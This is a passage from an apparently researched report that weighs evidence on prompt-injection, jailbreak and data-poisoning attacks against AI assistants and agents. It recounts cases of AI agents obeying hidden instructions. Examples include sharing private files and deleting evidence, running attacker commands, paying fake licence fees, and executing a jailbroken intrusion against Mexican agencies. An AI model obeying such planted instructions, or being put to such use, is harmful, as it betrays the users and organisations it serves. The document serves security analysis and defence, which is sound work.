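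Anthropic had already patched a related vulnerability in the same extension in May. The newsletter aicentral reports that the flaw, ClaudeBleed, let another extension direct Claude to share a private file with an outside address and then delete the evidence. Anthropic's patch made Claude ask for permission before sensitive actions, which protects only users who leave these requests switched on. Manifold rates its own finding as high severity by default but critical for users who let Claude act without asking.

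### No confirmed case with poisoned training data

No publicly confirmed incident combines poisoned training data with prompt injection. The closest reports are Semgrep's and Origin's July 2026 demonstrations of poisoned models, which had no victims.

Attackers may not need to combine prompt injection or jailbreaking with data poisoning. If an issue title was enough to get Claude to run commands for the attacker who targeted Cline, that attacker had no reason to spend months trying to plant examples in Anthropic's training data.

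Such an attack might also go unrecognised. An investigator who found a strange email followed by a harmful tool call would probably blame the injection and stop there, because the log would not record that the model had learned to obey that kind of email. To find out, the investigator would have to test many variations of the email and compare the model with a clean version, which may not exist. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that no such attack has occurred.

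### Delays and disputes over severity

The table compares how long several problems remained open after researchers told the vendor.

| Case | Kind of report | Vendor informed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Patched vulnerability | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Copirate 365 | Patched vulnerability | 2025 | Early 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Patched vulnerability | December 2025 | August 18, 2026 |
| Cline | Attack with victims | January 1, 2026 | Automation removed February 9, last token revoked February 17 |
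| Zenity's attack on OpenAI's browsing agent | Demonstration | January 2026 | No easy patch, as of August 2026 |

Cline fixed its flaw faster than Microsoft fixed EchoLeak or CoSnitch, yet Cline's is the only case in the table with known victims. The signs of an intruder in Cline's systems date from about a month after Khan's first report, so a prompt reply might have prevented the attack. Microsoft left CoSnitch open for about eight months, apparently without consequences. Luck may explain part of the difference, and another part may be that Khan's tool and a description of the same type of mistake were already public.

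Vendors and researchers also disagree about whether something is a flaw. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, at first classified one report as having no security impact, according to aicentral. After a later disclosure about a feature that gave Comet deep access to the user's computer, Perplexity disabled the feature without announcing the change. As with jailbreaks, vendors have an interest in low severity ratings, while researchers, many of whom work for security companies, gain attention from high ones.

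Severity scores measure what an attacker could do under stated conditions, so they are a poor guide to past harm. EchoLeak scored 9.3 but has no known victims. The Cline incident installed unwanted software on users' computers, but Cline described the effect as low.

### What case reports leave out

Researchers seldom publish failed attempts to break an assistant, so case reports don't show how many attempts a success took. The reports also concentrate on certain products. Four of the patched vulnerabilities were in versions of Copilot. Its wide use makes it attractive to researchers, and Microsoft gave each of these flaws a public CVE number, so the count doesn't show that Copilot is less secure than its competitors.

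Exploitation is hard to detect when the assistant acts under the employee's name, which limits what a statement of "no evidence" of exploitation can show. For EchoLeak, Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's stronger statement that attackers did not access sensitive user data. Microsoft runs the service and may have had good reasons for saying this, but outsiders can't check its logs.

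News reports can mislead in the other direction. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes a series of breaches in which hackers stole access tokens for AI services and used AI tools to speed up their attacks. These breaches did not require injecting instructions into a victim's assistant, but a count of headlines about AI and hacking would include them. A list of breaches sorted by immediate cause might record Cline's as a stolen token and omit the injection.

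## Measurements of attacks in the wild

Researchers measure attacks outside the laboratory mainly by examining prompts that pass through security products, searching the web for hidden instructions, watching criminal markets, and collecting AI developers' reports on misuse. They mostly count attempted attacks, which may not have succeeded.

| Source | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
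| Security firms' logs | Prompts that a detector flagged | Attacks the detector doesn't recognise, organisations that don't use the product, and usually whether the model obeyed |
| Web crawls | Pages with recognisable instructions to AI | Email, private documents, most social media, and instructions in unusual wording |
| Criminal markets | Advertisements and discussions | Private sales, and whether the tools work or buyers use them |
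| Developers' misuse reports | Misuse that the developer noticed and chose to describe | Undetected misuse, and models that people run on their own computers |

Many of the figures come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they count. The counts may still be right, but these companies benefit from defining attacks broadly and publishing alarming headlines.

### A rise in long malicious prompts

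According to Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, a page promoting the security company's annual report, indirect prompt injections rose fivefold in three months, but the report itself, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), measured something narrower.

Check Point Research measured how often Check Point's own product flagged prompts as malicious. The detection rate for short prompts stayed roughly the same, while the rate for long ones rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts. Check Point Research attributes the rise to indirect injection because long prompts often contain web pages, documents or tool results. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, since a user can also paste in a long jailbreak.

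Many of the detections could be false alarms. The hypothetical filter discussed earlier, which wrongly flagged 1% of clean items, would have produced a rate like May's even with no attacks. A constant false-alarm rate can't explain an increase, but longer documents give a detector more text to misjudge, and a change in the detector or the customers could also have contributed. The published rates are medians, given without the number of prompts or a definition of a long prompt. Even a correct detection shows only that malicious text reached the product, and some of that text may come from customers testing their own systems.

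### Instructions planted on web pages

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They found 27,860 matches in 1.2 billion web addresses. More than half of the matches were false positives, such as tutorials about injection. The remaining 12,075 instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Adding results from two services that scan the internet for servers brought the total to 15,387.

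Site operators had planted about 81% of the instructions in Common Crawl themselves. Outsiders had planted the rest, with 17.6% in material they had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% in comments and other user posts. The table shows the apparent purposes of all 15,387 instructions, some of which had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
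| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

These purposes can overlap, as when Alibaba Cloud's anti-abuse prompts asked for users' local data.

Only nine of the instructions were requests for a system prompt, although obtaining one was the most common goal in the attacks Check Point reviewed in late 2025. The attackers in the two sources probably differ, since someone who wants a company's system prompt can usually type into its chatbot directly.

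Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions tried to override the model's task outright. However, many of the phrases they searched for were themselves override instructions, so the high share partly reflects how they searched. The search could miss an attack that presents a payment as a routine step in the user's task, since it might contain none of those phrases.

Most of the instructions were not new. Of the pages that had an older copy available, 93% already contained an instruction three months earlier and 66% a year earlier. These figures don't show how long instructions last, because the sample leaves out pages whose instructions were gone by October 2025. About a third of the instructions in the body of web pages were gone when the researchers checked again in January 2026.

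In April 2026, Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl for prompt injections. It used search phrases to find candidates, its Gemini model to classify them and people to check the classifications. Google found pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI away, along with a few simple attempts to steal data or delete files. It found little use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands.

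*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports more alarming figures. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of its detections, and attempts to get past AI content moderation made up 9.5%. By comparison, only about 1% of the instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' data tried to make an AI run harmful commands. However, Unit 42 doesn't give the total number of detections, and a security product may come across more malicious sites than a general archive does. One page in its data contained 24 attempts to get a fraudulent advertisement past an AI reviewer, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a reviewer in real use.

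### How often models obey these instructions

Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of the instructions, with each page given in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models followed them most often, in 8% of runs where software had reduced the page to plain text, which removes the clues that an instruction was hidden. Commercial models with secret weights followed them in 5 of 800 runs.

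Some of this resistance was accidental, because about a quarter of the runs on the raw page data failed when the input was too long for the model. In six cases, a model output a warning about the instruction but still followed it. The models had no tools, so the test cannot show how a browsing agent would behave. It also cannot show whether any real visitor's AI followed the instruction.

### Websites that ask agents for money

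Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes two live campaigns with clearer criminal aims. In the first, a website posed as documentation for a software package. Hidden text told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error, and the site let them pay by card or cryptocurrency. In the second, a website imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and told models to treat it as the genuine site.

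The attempts were real, but the successes Zscaler reports come from its own tests. The company built an agent that could browse and make payments without a spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox without real money. Four models paid. Two models accepted the fake DeBank site, each in a different test, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the official site for comparison. Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact", which is too strong for a sandbox test.

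The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received only payments larger than the site requested, so Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier attacks. Some victims may still have paid by card, which the wallet would not show. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the attackers may have deliberately set a small price to stay within most agents' spending limits.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-written entry in its public incident database, records unauthorised payments and financial losses, but Zscaler's report shows neither. The OECD warns that the entries do not represent its official views, but a researcher counting incidents from the database would count this attempt as a success. The researcher could also count some incidents twice, since one site from the payment campaign also appears among Unit 42's cases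 from March.

### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have begun to sell tools for indirect injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) reports advertisements on closed forums for programs that hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (August 2026) relies on Proofpoint's research, so it is not independent confirmation.

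Proofpoint calls these techniques experimental and had not yet seen regular or large-scale hidden-text attacks. It suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. This caution is more believable because it runs against Proofpoint's commercial interest as a seller of email security.

A May 2026 bulletin from Check Point Research describes phishing emails with invisible text meant to mislead AI email filters. Finding such an email proves that someone attempted the attack, but not that the text got the email past a filter.

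Advertisements are poor evidence that a tool works. Rapid7 notes little independent verification of GhostGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. A leak from WormGPT, a similar service, is better evidence of demand because it exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 customers. But Check Point Research reports that criminals themselves complained that such services were technically weak. Sophos has also seen more criminals trying to hire AI specialists since January 2026, which shows interest in the technology but not what they achieve with it.

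### Jailbreaks in real misuse

Check Point Research reports that most criminals use ordinary commercial models and often get around the safety rules by splitting a task into harmless-looking steps. Much of the evidence comes from AI developers. Google has documented state-backed and criminal groups using Gemini to research targets, write phishing messages and build tools. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported similar abuse of their models.

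AI developers' reports can show that misuse happens, but they don't give a reliable rate. Criminals use stolen accounts, so their activity looks like the owner's. One campaign collected logins for AI services from more than 30,000 files that programmers had accidentally left exposed online. Not all misuse requires a jailbreak, since a model may have no reason to refuse a criminal who asks it to translate an email or fix a program.

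The clearest success is a breach of nine Mexican government agencies. Citing industry reports, Check Point says that one person used Claude Code to break in and GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data, and that AI ran 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. The attacker had put a jailbreak in a configuration file that Claude Code loads at the start of every session, so they never had to repeat it. This resembles a poisoned memory, except that the attacker planted the text in their own agent. Criminal forums now sell such files ready-made. The case shows that a jailbreak can contribute to serious harm, but the number of commands is little evidence of what the attacker could have done without AI.

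Check Point Research also examined messages from The Gentlemen, a ransomware group with more than 330 published victims by May 2026. Its members preferred Chinese commercial models because they refused fewer requests, and one member recommended a version of Qwen with its refusals removed. The group had considered running its own model but did not know how. Its administrator built a management tool in three days with help from AI. The victim count covers all of the group's attacks, and the messages don't show how many depended on AI or a jailbreak.

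### Poisoned public data

Poisoning is harder to count than injection, because a poisoned page can look like ordinary text. In one large case, the Pravda network published an estimated 3.6 million articles on about 150 websites in 2024 to spread pro-Russian claims through AI systems. Check Point Research cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time.

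The claims reached users, but the audit's overall figure does not show whether the chatbots learned them in training, found them in a live web search or picked them up from another outlet. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because a bad search result is much easier to remove than something a model has learned.

Check Point Research also argues that the experiment with 250 poisoned documents shows that much smaller groups could carry out large-scale poisoning. This goes beyond the evidence, because the models in that experiment only learned to produce gibberish, and spreading a political claim is a very different task.

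In the payment campaign that Zscaler reported, the attackers also manipulated search results, and their site came first in a search for the software package it claimed to document. The package was fake, so few genuine pages would have competed for its name. Outranking the documentation of a real package would be much harder.

A study confirmed that the corrupted material from anti-crawler tools mentioned earlier had contaminated training data, but it did not establish that the contamination changed any model's behaviour.

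Attackers have had clearer successes with code repositories, mainly using conventional malware. Check Point Research reports that a campaign called Megalodon hit more than 5,500 repositories in one afternoon and planted itself in Claude Code and other AI coding tools. That count doesn't measure how many agents later did something harmful. Check Point Research also found weaknesses in 40% of 10,000 Model Context Protocol servers, but this figure doesn't count attacks.

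Collections of downloadable models are even harder to survey for poisoning. A scanner can look for malicious code packaged with a model, but a backdoor may exist only in the weights, where it is much harder to find.
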